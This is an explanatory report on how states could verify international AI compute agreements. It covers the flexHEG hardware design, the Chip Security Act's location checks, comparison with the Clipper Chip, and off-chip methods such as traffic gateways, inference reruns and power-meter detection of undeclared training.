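| A and B | C alone | The baseline rules |

When states A, B and C must all approve a new rule, C can veto it, but A and B can then use the vote on extending the old rule to make demands of C. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that any two of three approvers could do this to the third. Letting a single state grant extensions would solve that problem, but C could then publicly sign a stricter rule and secretly extend the old one for some of its own data centers. Chips could report which rules they are running, but C might claim that the chips running the old rule had been lost in transit.

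The baseline rules are also difficult to build. They have to work when an owner has installed nothing new, so nobody could reliably force owners to fix a loophole discovered later. Aarne and Petrie doubt that early versions of flexHEG could include baseline rules, and without them every chip in the example would lock on 1 April.

### Agreements that verify and agreements that enforce

States could use the same hardware to verify compliance without letting it block computation. In a verification-based agreement, chips produce evidence, and a state that breaks the rules or stops providing proof risks retaliation from the others. In an enforcement-based agreement, like the one in the example, the chips won't run a prohibited job. No state can then suddenly abandon the rules, and the rules bind even a group that doesn't fear punishment.

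Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to compare the two. Let continued cooperation be worth 1 to each of two rivals, and let winning an AI race be worth *w*. If the agreement collapses, the race ends in catastrophe for both with probability *d*. Otherwise, the state that cheated first wins with probability *p*. Losing is worth nothing. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

*w*(1 − *d*)*p* < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, the agreement holds as long as the first cheater's chance of winning is below 74 percent. If winning is worth 2, that figure falls to 56 percent, so the result depends heavily on how much leaders want to win. In the model, losing to a rival is also no better than catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie admit can make cheating look less tempting than it is.

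Designers of an enforcement system conclude that verification alone would probably be more stable. Under verification, if state A cheats and state B notices, B can respond immediately with its unrestricted chips, which keeps A's advantage small. Under enforcement, if A secretly unlocks its own chips, B's remain locked while A pulls ahead. But a verification-based agreement could collapse very fast, since both sides would have many unrestricted chips ready to use. Still, states should take seriously that these designers lean towards using their own system only for verification.

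As a compromise, an owner could lock its own chips into a rule for a fixed period, in a way that others can check. For example, it could bind its chips for six months on condition that another owner does the same.

Enforcement also requires rules precise enough for a chip to apply. Dalrymple originally imagined devices that would enforce a shared ruleset so reliably that no authority would need to know where they were. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, now consider this infeasible, at least for early versions. For example, a chip cannot distinguish a search for software flaws meant to repair them from one meant to exploit them.

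### What exists and how long the rest would take

Ansari's taxonomy, published in April 2026, rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Some appear at more than one level, depending on the version:

| Rating | Main examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud providers' usage records, power monitoring, on-site inspections, export controls |
| Near term | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registries, attestation on commercial hardware |
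| Needs research | On-chip metering, proof of how a developer trained a model, flexHEG records, off-switches, licences that hardware enforces |
| Speculative | On-chip limits on links, training runs that several states must sign |

The mechanisms that a treaty between rivals would need most are mainly in the bottom two rows. Ansari found that nobody had manufactured flexHEG or the scattered-block design, or tested either against physical attack. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks unachievable.

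Ansari cites a development time of 18 months to four years, and the chips would then take about four years to spread. Counting from April 2026, the process would end between late 2031 and spring 2034. Governments can require new features most easily while a few companies in friendly countries make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari expects that leverage to erode by about 2032 on a pessimistic view and 2036 on an optimistic one, as China builds its own industry, training spreads across more sites, and developers need less computation for the same results. On the pessimistic view, a slow programme could therefore finish about two years after governments lose that leverage.

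These dates are uncertain because Ansari rated the mechanisms from published work, without formally surveying experts, and took the development estimate from an earlier report led by Aarne, one of flexHEG's designers. At least one rating also seems too pessimistic. Ansari placed workload attestation under "needs research" partly because GPUs could not yet attest jobs that ran on several of them, but Nvidia already offered this within a single server. The broader conclusion is more secure, since new chip designs take years and the work has barely begun. Ansari advises governments to fund the research now but not to pass laws that assume it has succeeded.

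### Could these chips make exports easier?

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, argues that built-in verification would let the United States sell chips more widely. At present, a government that worries about misuse can do little except block a sale or accept the risk. If a chip could prove what it had done, and a valuable model would run only on such chips, the government could approve buyers it would otherwise turn away. IFP compares this to the odometer, which made used cars easier to sell because buyers no longer had to trust the seller about the mileage. It proposes a three-year public research programme costing about $30 million. IFP's essay was written by someone who also worked on the flexHEG reports, so it is not independent support for their proposal.

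O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, make a more modest version of the argument. They doubt that governments would lift existing controls without extremely high confidence in the hardware. They think chips that can report their location could more feasibly spare third countries from new controls meant to stop smuggling. That seems more realistic, and the prospect of avoiding new controls gives chip makers a commercial reason to cooperate.

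### Cost, old chips and the power to sign

Nobody knows what flexHEG would cost at scale. Petrie and Aarne guess that data-center owners would tolerate added costs of 1 to 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent if regulations required it, and 20 percent with strong political backing. These guesses serve as targets for the design. They estimate that a serious outside effort to develop a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million, which is small compared with spending on AI data centers. Disruption may be the bigger unknown, since a false alarm could halt a training run or, with the harshest tamper response, destroy an expensive chip.

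Chips already in use are a harder problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) acknowledges that a significant share of the world's computing power would remain outside any such system during a long transition, but predicts that the share would shrink as new chips spread. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG would displace the others in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. They base this on Epoch AI's finding that the stock of Nvidia computing power was doubling every 10 months. At that rate, if every new chip had the feature, the old ones would make up about 8 percent of the total after three years.

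That reply works for the frontier, but old chips don't become less powerful as their share falls. If better algorithms let a developer build a dangerous model on 2026 hardware, the remaining old chips could be enough. Petrie and Aarne suggest adding guarantee processors and tamper-evident seals to existing servers. This might take two to four years if integration goes smoothly, and inspectors would first have to find the servers.

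The last objection is about who approves the rules and licences. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, calls the key that signs licences "the locus of governance authority." A government that held the key alone could shut down another country's data centers by declining to renew their licences. Ansari expects many states to find that unacceptable, however good the engineering is.

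Proponents mainly reply that states could divide the power, but the effect depends on how they divide it. If a licence from any one of several states is enough, no single state can switch off a rival's chips, but each can license its own companies to break the rules. If every state must sign, no state can license a violation alone, but any of them can shut down everyone else's chips by refusing. Baseline rules would reduce the risk of a shutdown, if engineers could build them. Aarne and Petrie would also like to rule out abusive updates in advance, but they concede that nobody knows how to define "abusive" precisely enough for a chip to detect.

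They also reply that verification-only chips avoid most of the danger, because the chips have no off-switch and owners always know what they are proving and can refuse. This is fairly convincing for relations between states, but less so for a company whose own government orders it to hand over the proof.

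## Location checks on exported chips and the case against built-in controls

FlexHEG's designers want several states to write the rules that chips follow, but the US Congress is close to passing a simpler rule that the US would write alone. The Chip Security Act would require some way of checking that exported AI chips had not gone to China or another country under a US arms embargo. Chip makers, security analysts and the Chinese government have objected to the idea, and many of their objections would also apply to a treaty.

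The bill is a response to smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The figure is very uncertain because prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, but researchers have to guess how many others have gone undetected. Still, few people now dispute that smuggling happens. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged it to senators on 3 December.

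### What a signal's delay can prove

In June 2025 the think tank CNAS (2025) recommended that chip designers add software with which an owner could prove that a chip was not in China. The leading method is delay-based location verification, often called "ping-based":

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
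3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature, which shows which chip replied.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

No signal can outrun light. If the round trip takes time *t*, and light travels at speed *c*, then the chip's distance *d* from the server satisfies

*d* ≤ *ct*/2.

The calculation divides by two because the signal travels to the chip and back. Light covers about 300,000 km a second in a vacuum, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 300,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km. Light in optical fibre moves at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. The lower limit is reliable only if the signal stayed in fibre the whole way. A smuggler could send it part of the way by radio, which is faster, so an inspector who expects cheating should use 1,500 km.

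Suppose a Malaysian cloud company buys some GPUs, and the nearest landmark server is in Singapore. Hainan, in the far south of China, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is not there. A reply after 15 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 2,250 km, which does not rule out Hainan, even if the chip is in Kuala Lumpur and the network was slow. The check is harder near China. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the border, so a server there would have to receive a reply in less than a millisecond to show that a chip is outside China.

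An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look nearer, because nobody can sign the random number before it arrives. This is the method's main advantage over GPS. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the method as much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. GPS signals also have trouble getting through data-center walls, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

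The time the chip spends signing makes the distance limit looser. If signing takes 2 of the 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for only 8, so the chip is within 1,200 km. An inspector can safely subtract those 2 milliseconds only if the owner cannot make the chip sign faster.

Under an agreement between states, an inspector from state B may want to know whether the GPU that answered an attestation request is in the declared building or in another one across town. If the signing time varied by even a tenth of a millisecond, the distance would be uncertain by 15 km. The response delay can therefore often be used to identify the country a GPU is in, but probably not the building.

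The method fails completely if someone extracts the private key. A smuggler could load the key into a cheap device near the landmark server, ship the chip to China, and pass every check. Officials also learn little about a chip that has no internet connection. It may fail to respond because it was smuggled, because it is broken, or because its owner has deliberately kept it offline in a secure facility. Officials can treat a missing response as a reason to visit, but not as proof of smuggling.

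Even a perfect location check does not show who is using a chip or what they are doing with it. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats these as separate problems. A Chinese company could rent a GPU in Malaysia over the internet, and the GPU would still pass every location check. A state could also break a promise to limit its training runs without moving any chips.

### Pings compared with inspections

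The most careful public assessment is *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It evaluates each way of locating chips by whether officials can verify the result, how accurate it is, how well it resists cheating, and whether they can repeat it.

They considered inspectors' visits, chips sent in by post, video inspections, inventory software, and several kinds of geolocation. Only visits and ping-based geolocation met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, according to Tavenner, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

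The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario, so the ranking is fairly robust, at least within the model. The benefit to national security is much less certain, because the researchers think no one can know how many smugglers the added cost and risk would deter.

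CSET therefore recommends a central ping system, with inspectors visiting sites to follow up suspicious results. One organisation would keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. An independent operator certified by the Commerce Department would run the servers, so that no company would have to report on its own customers. Commerce would let companies try different methods before it decided whether to require one.

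The researchers expect the whole system to have a "feasible but non-trivial" cost. Transformer reports research suggesting that the necessary firmware update might cost under $1 million to roll out, but that figure doesn't cover years of running servers and sending out inspectors. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that the update could be cheap because Nvidia's chips already contain the communications hardware they need.

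A government could put the signing function in software, firmware or the chip's circuits. Software is cheapest but easiest to attack, and new circuits would be the most secure but can't help with chips already sold. CSET prefers firmware as a compromise, according to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critical reading of CSET's study. R Street adds that the system would need 39 to 500 landmark servers, and that some export-controlled chips lack the trusted execution environment it would use.

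### How the bill changed

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would have required security mechanisms on advanced AI chips before export, possibly including periodic check-ins with a server, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

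The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its own version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the committee gave the government up to a year to impose the main requirement, longer than the original bill allowed. He suspects industry pressure was the reason. The committee also made on-site inspections one of several acceptable methods instead of requiring pings.

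In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), allows four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company that keeps secure control of them, or from another organisation Commerce considers reliable;
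- pings from a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- anything else that Commerce decides can show with significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* praises the bill for letting companies choose their own method. But the June text would let Commerce require different mechanisms for different regions and companies. A buyer in a country with a lot of smuggling might have to accept pings, while a buyer elsewhere might only have to file statements.

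If the president had signed the June text on 1 January 2027, the timetable would have been:

| Step | Deadline | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose | 210 days after enactment | 30 July 2027 |
| Commerce publishes draft rules | 270 days after enactment | 28 September 2027 |
| Final rules, with a mechanism required for exported chips | One year after enactment | 1 January 2028 |
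| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | Two years after enactment | 1 January 2029 |
| Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms | Up to two years after that assessment | 1 January 2031 |

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, rightly notes that the text calls the inspections "periodic" but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. A company that knows when the inspectors are coming can borrow chips to fill its racks or move incriminating equipment out. Commerce could fix this in its rules without waiting for Congress.

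Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the negotiated defense bill, which a senior House Republican released on 8 December 2026, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. A former White House official told them the bill would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require the Commerce Department to issue a licensing rule for remote access to AI chips. That rule would address the rented GPU in Malaysia, which a location check can't catch.

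The same official said that negotiators had softened a separate measure on chipmaking equipment, so some of the June details on location checks may also have changed. According to Techkoll's Swedish news report *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), the bill was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December, and both chambers still had to hold final votes. The Chip Security Act was therefore close to becoming law.

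### Is the technology ready?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." In November Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia representatives had privately told him they could do what the bill required, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this."

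Foster wants the bill to pass and has nothing from Nvidia in writing, so the account alone would be fairly weak evidence, but Nvidia's later actions support it. On 30 November the company said that cloud firms outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs must use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which shows where each chip is. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it relies partly on communication delays.

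The claim that location checks are infeasible is therefore hard to defend. The objection that they are untested still has some force, because honest customers who install a tool are an easy test, and the system also has to work when the owner controls the building, the network and the chip and is trying to fool it. Nvidia's arrangement lacks the independent operator that CSET recommends, since Nvidia both sells the chips and runs the tool. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate that no company could stop smuggling alone.

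Security analysts worry more that the tracking system would make every honest buyer's chips less secure. R Street argues that a new communication path into the trusted execution environment would weaken the part of the chip meant to protect customers' data. The landmark servers would need a network path to every tracked chip, so they would also attract attackers, who could flood them with traffic or interfere with the timing of replies.

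The worry about new firmware is reasonable, because any added code can contain flaws, and a flaw here could expose customers who have never smuggled chips. But the communication path is less new than R Street suggests. GPUs in confidential mode already send signed evidence to Nvidia's verification service, and a location check could use a similarly short exchange in which a server sends a random number and the chip returns a signature. This need not give the server access to the customer's data or the ability to run commands.

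An attack on the servers would also mainly cause false alarms. By slowing down replies, an attacker could make it seem that a chip in Malaysia might be in China, but not that a chip in China was in Malaysia. A false alarm could still be a serious problem if it made an honest company lose its next shipment. The June text would give companies reasonable time to verify or repair a mechanism that fails.

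Some critics reject the whole approach. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, considered the original bill unworkable and likely to do more harm than good. Supporters reply that an imperfect check can still be useful, and AI Frontiers argues that even an insecure one could give officials an early sign of where to look. This is a good defense of using location checks to catch smugglers, since finding some is better than finding none. It applies less well to a treaty, because one large hidden cluster could defeat the treaty's purpose.

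### The H20 and the fear of back doors

A government that buys chips from a rival state has a further reason to object. It has to worry about back doors (hidden ways around a system's normal protections) and kill switches (which let someone disable a device remotely), particularly if it uses the chips for defense.

China raised this fear over the H20, a weakened chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The US government restricted its sale in April 2025, then said in July it would allow sales again. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the chip. The agency cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Chinese authorities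 then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

The agency presented no technical evidence that the H20 could track its users or shut itself down, so the episode is weak evidence about what the chip can do. China also had other reasons to put pressure on Nvidia, such as building up domestic chip makers like Huawei. But Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act less than three months earlier, and the proposal alone gave China a public reason to distrust American hardware, even though Congress had not passed it.

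Nvidia's public position was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that a deliberate weakness in a chip would eventually help attackers as well as the government that asked for it. He distinguished such built-in controls from optional software that a customer can switch off. Fleet Intelligence began as optional software. Nvidia now requires some foreign customers to use it, although it is still software and not a kill switch.

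*The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's defense of the bill, replies that supporters don't want back doors or kill switches either, and that the act explicitly forbids them. But the June text does not clearly ban kill switches. It provides only that nothing in the section may be construed to "direct" Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside an approved area.

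The later deadlines make this a serious objection. Two years after enactment, Commerce would have to study methods for preventing "unauthorized use" of the chips, and it could then require the stronger mechanisms it found appropriate. A suspicious foreign buyer could read this as permission to start with location checks and add something harsher later. Congress could answer the objection with one sentence prohibiting remote disabling outright.

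### The Clipper Chip

Reber and other critics compare built-in controls to the Clipper Chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. The National Security Agency designed it to encrypt telephone calls while leaving the government able to listen with legal authority. It worked roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer gave each chip its own secret key, and the government split a copy of the key between two federal agencies.
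2. At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a temporary key to encrypt the conversation.
3. Each chip sent an extra block of data containing that temporary key, encrypted so that only someone with the chip's secret key could recover it. The receiving chip refused to work without a valid block.
4. Investigators with authorisation could collect both halves of the secret key from the agencies, recover the temporary key and decrypt the call.

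In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that the Clipper chip checked whether the block was valid using only a 16-bit checksum, a short number computed from data to detect errors. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a user trying random blocks would need about that many attempts on average to find one that passed. The user could then use the chip's strong encryption without giving the government a usable key. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government had largely abandoned the scheme by 1996.

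The comparison with Clipper is weaker for location pings than for other controls. Clipper gave the government a way to read private conversations, whereas a reply to a ping contains only an identity and a signature. Clipper's encryption method was also secret, but a government could publish the code that answers pings and let foreign engineers check it. It is harder to see how anyone could rule out a back door elsewhere in the chip.

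Clipper is a closer match for licences that can switch chips off. The two agencies that held the keys belonged to the same government, so splitting the keys did little to reassure foreigners. FlexHEG's designers would divide approval among rival states, which answers part of that complaint. But Clipper's back door drew political opposition, and Blaze's attack showed that users could evade the control anyway. A chip that several states trusted to enforce a treaty could fail in the same way.

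### Would an American rule get in the way of a joint one?

The June text is one-sided. It would not apply to chips inside the United States, but it would let Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. A joint agreement would need both countries to open their data centers to the same checks and see the same results.

American conduct outside the bill may do as much damage. In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips, as quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Law enforcement used the trackers to combat smuggling, and they were not built into the chips. Still, a government that knows about them has reason to doubt that a declared tracking function is the only one.

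An American rule could also push buyers towards chips that no American system covers. The June text therefore lets Commerce waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on US competitiveness and other export powers are not enough to deal with rival foreign chips. A waiver might protect Nvidia's sales, but it would not put a location check on Huawei's chips. A joint system would have to include Huawei's chips too, since a treaty limited to American hardware would miss a growing part of China's computing power.

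There are arguments on the other side. Commerce and the chip companies would learn how often chips that haven't been smuggled fail to respond to a location check, how to track resold hardware, and how smugglers react. Negotiators would need to know all of this. The June text also requires Commerce to recommend, where appropriate, looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms. Third countries might welcome accepting these mechanisms in return for looser rules, which O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues saw as the realistic use of location reports.

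The method itself favours neither side. China could put its own landmark servers in agreed locations and use clocks it trusted to measure the delay to chips in the United States, while American servers measured the delay to chips in China. Neither state would have to rely on the other's timer, though both would still have to trust the key inside each chip.

The Chip Security Act would probably make joint controls easier to build with America's allies and customers, but harder to negotiate with China. The H20 dispute is the best evidence of the difficulty with China, though China's commercial motives make it hard to say how much of its suspicion was sincere. A rule limited to location, with public code and a real ban on remote disabling, would do less harm than one that did not rule out a kill switch. If China still refused every new function inside an American chip, the two governments could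 try to verify promises with equipment outside the chip.

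## The case for checking from outside the chip

Equipment outside the chip can copy the data entering and leaving a data center, measure its machines' electricity use, and let inspectors rerun a sample of the work elsewhere. Supporters of this approach want rivals to avoid trusting any processor the other side made. If an AI chip is used to verify its own work, a cheater has to defeat only that chip, and fixing a flaw in its circuits may require replacing it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that replacing 4 million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate sensors can be much simpler than AI chips. Both sides can take samples apart, and technicians can install the sensors in existing data centers.

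### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work, by which they mean thousands of chips running for months:

| Layer | Type | What it offers state B | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | On-chip | Signed records of code and data | B may distrust the chip's maker |
| Network taps | Off-chip | Copies of data that chips or servers exchange | The most thorough taps need redesigned networking hardware |
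| Analog sensors | Off-chip | Readings such as power use, to compare with declared work | Imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Personnel | Deliberate reports from staff | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Personnel | Contradictions between people's accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Personnel | Evidence that needs no cooperation from state A | Other countries can't easily check it |

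Any one layer, if complete, could in principle verify compliance alone, but Baker and colleagues want several because any of them might fail. Suppose two layers each miss one violation in five. If their failures are unrelated, both will miss the same violation only one time in 25. But if one trick defeats both, the second layer adds no protection against it, so it helps to combine layers that depend on very different things.

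The layers also protect one another. To falsify a sensor's readings, A would need technicians to tamper with it, and any of them might tell B. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini, so a frontier project has many potential witnesses. But a government could confine the cheating to a small, closely watched group, and there may be fewer witnesses as AI takes over more of the engineering.

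Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, so states could start with those. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until engineers solve a long list of research problems.

### Recording a data center's traffic

A tap on every link between AI chips would give B the fullest view, but chip makers would have to open up or redesign proprietary hardware. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose watching only the connections between a data center and the outside world. Their "Secure Gateway Device" would work roughly like this:

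1. A seals the data center so that all its traffic has to pass through the gateway, and B monitors the building.
2. The gateway overwrites any part of a packet's header that A could choose freely. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that A can't hide messages in the headers or the timing.
3. It computes a hash of each batch of traffic and sends only the hashes to B.
4. Passive splitters, which divide the light in an optical fibre without processing it, give each side a copy of the signals it needs to check. A can confirm that B receives nothing except hashes, and B can confirm that A hasn't altered them.
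5. A stores the full traffic.
6. Later, B picks some of the hashes at random. A sends the matching data to a neutral facility, which reruns the work and checks whether the result produces the same hash.

The hashes commit A to its data. B can't reverse a hash to read the data, but it could try guessing. If each hash covered a single token of a chatbot's answer, B could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and look for the match. Hashing 100 packets together makes such guessing infeasible.

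The gateway can't simply fill the header fields with zeros, because some of them have to be unpredictable to stop attackers from hijacking connections. But whoever chose the values could use them to send messages. A data center that opens a connection picks a port number from about 28,000 options, which is enough to carry nearly 15 bits of secret data each time. The two states therefore produce the numbers together:

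1. A's device and B's device each pick a random number.
2. Each sends the other a commitment to its number, such as a hash of the number and some random padding.
3. After both commitments have arrived, the devices reveal their numbers and check them against the commitments.
4. They combine the numbers with XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match.

If A picked 1011 and B picked 0110, the result is 1101. A had to commit before it saw B's number, so it couldn't steer the result, and neither could B. The result is random as long as at least one of them chose randomly. The devices prepare these numbers in bulk, so packets don't have to wait for them.

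Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They estimate that 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, would send out at most 1,260 petabytes a year. With 28-terabyte disks at €500 each, A could store all this output for about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. The real storage cost should be lower because the estimate assumes very wasteful formatting, but the estimate leaves out the cost of the neutral facility and of sealing the building.

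When the design came out in June 2026, nobody had built the gateway, though most of its parts exist. The German stock exchange already uses similar taps to record trades, and other researchers have built devices that clean packet headers at 100 gigabits a second. The team's software simulation reached about 39 megabits a second.

The design also doesn't stop A from running a secret job inside the data center. It is meant only to stop A from getting the results out unnoticed, and A might still hide them in the answers of a permitted model. Current methods of rerunning a model tolerate small differences, which leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. In a cluster of 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity, that adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. Faked hardware failures could carry only about 1,000 bits a day, which is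 too little to move a model but possibly enough for a one-sentence answer to an important question.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

The formula for an auditor's chance of finding an unapproved transfer also works here. If A misreports 1 percent of the segments in its log and B reruns 300 chosen at random, the probability that B finds at least one bad segment is

1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.95, or 95 percent.

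The number of checks B needs doesn't grow with the size of the log, so sampling stays practical even for a huge data center. Catching a misreporting rate of 0.1 percent takes more checks, and Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 would do it with 96 percent probability.

The 95 percent figure depends on several assumptions:

- A commits to its log before B chooses the samples, and A can't predict the choice.
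- The log covers all the work.
- A has to misreport many segments to gain anything. If one bad segment in a million is enough, 300 checks find it only 0.03 percent of the time.
- Every bad segment fails when B reruns it. If only half of them fail, B's chance drops to 1 − 0.995<sup>300</sup>, or 78 percent.
- Every honest segment passes. If one in 1,000 fails because of rounding, B will get at least one false alarm in 26 percent of its 300-segment checks.

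The last two assumptions are hard to satisfy together, because computers can get different results from the same calculation even when nobody is cheating. Chips round their results as they go, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down each time, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. A GPU may add numbers in a different order depending on its type, its software and how many requests it is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a language model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs, even though it was set to choose the most likely token every time.

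Their own method tolerates some disagreement. A and B use the same random seed to choose tokens, so only rounding can make honest outputs differ, and more than 98 percent of the tokens then match. To set the tolerance, B runs the approved model on trusted machines of every permitted type and scores how far their outputs differ from B's reference. It flags only batches that score outside this range. The method could reliably detect within 300 tokens when a provider had substituted a cheaper, compressed version of the model. But when the range had to cover two types of GPU, small changes to one of the tested models became harder to detect.

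In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) tries to verify inference without a tolerance. Ordinary inference software gave bit-for-bit identical results whenever Cankaya reran it on the same type of GPU with the same software, settings and number of simultaneous requests. The exceptions were a few routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. A would therefore have to log its set-up and the number of requests in each batch, and B could treat any mismatch as a failure. This would also remove most of A's room to hide data in a model's answers.

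Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that predicts the exact results of four types of Nvidia GPU, so B wouldn't need to trust an Nvidia chip to check one. But an expert interviewed for Baker and colleagues' paper estimated that emulating AI chips takes around 10,000 times as long as running them, so emulation is practical only for small samples.

These results are for inference, and training is harder to check. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) notes that small discrepancies can build up over a training run until the rerun produces a different model. B could limit this by rerunning short segments between saved copies of the model. But A might skip the training and fabricate copies that pass the test, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an open problem.

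### What a power meter can reveal

B can rerun only the work that A declared. To look for undeclared work, B can measure how much electricity A's chips draw. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200. The data covers 23.4 hours in which the GPU sat idle, trained a small language model (168 million parameters), ran inference, or did other computing. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work (idle time and inference), so the detector needed no examples of cheating.

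The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a separate test, it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The detector's accuracy depends on its reference recordings, which have to come from A's machines. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the alarm stayed on almost continuously while the GPU was idle. Inspectors would notice that failure, but they might not notice a second one. When idle time was missing from the recordings used to train the detector but present in those used to set its alarm threshold, the detector raised no alarms and missed all 188 bursts.

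A could also sabotage the recordings. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the threshold completely hid one kind of disguised training. Inspectors could test the detector by running training themselves, but ordinary training still set off the alarm in this case, so they would have to disguise theirs as well as A does.

The experiment is also far smaller than a frontier training run, and Kimpson didn't adapt the disguises to the detector, as a state would. False alarms could be a serious problem at scale, since one every 8.8 hours on each GPU would mean more than 11,000 an hour in a cluster of 100,000.

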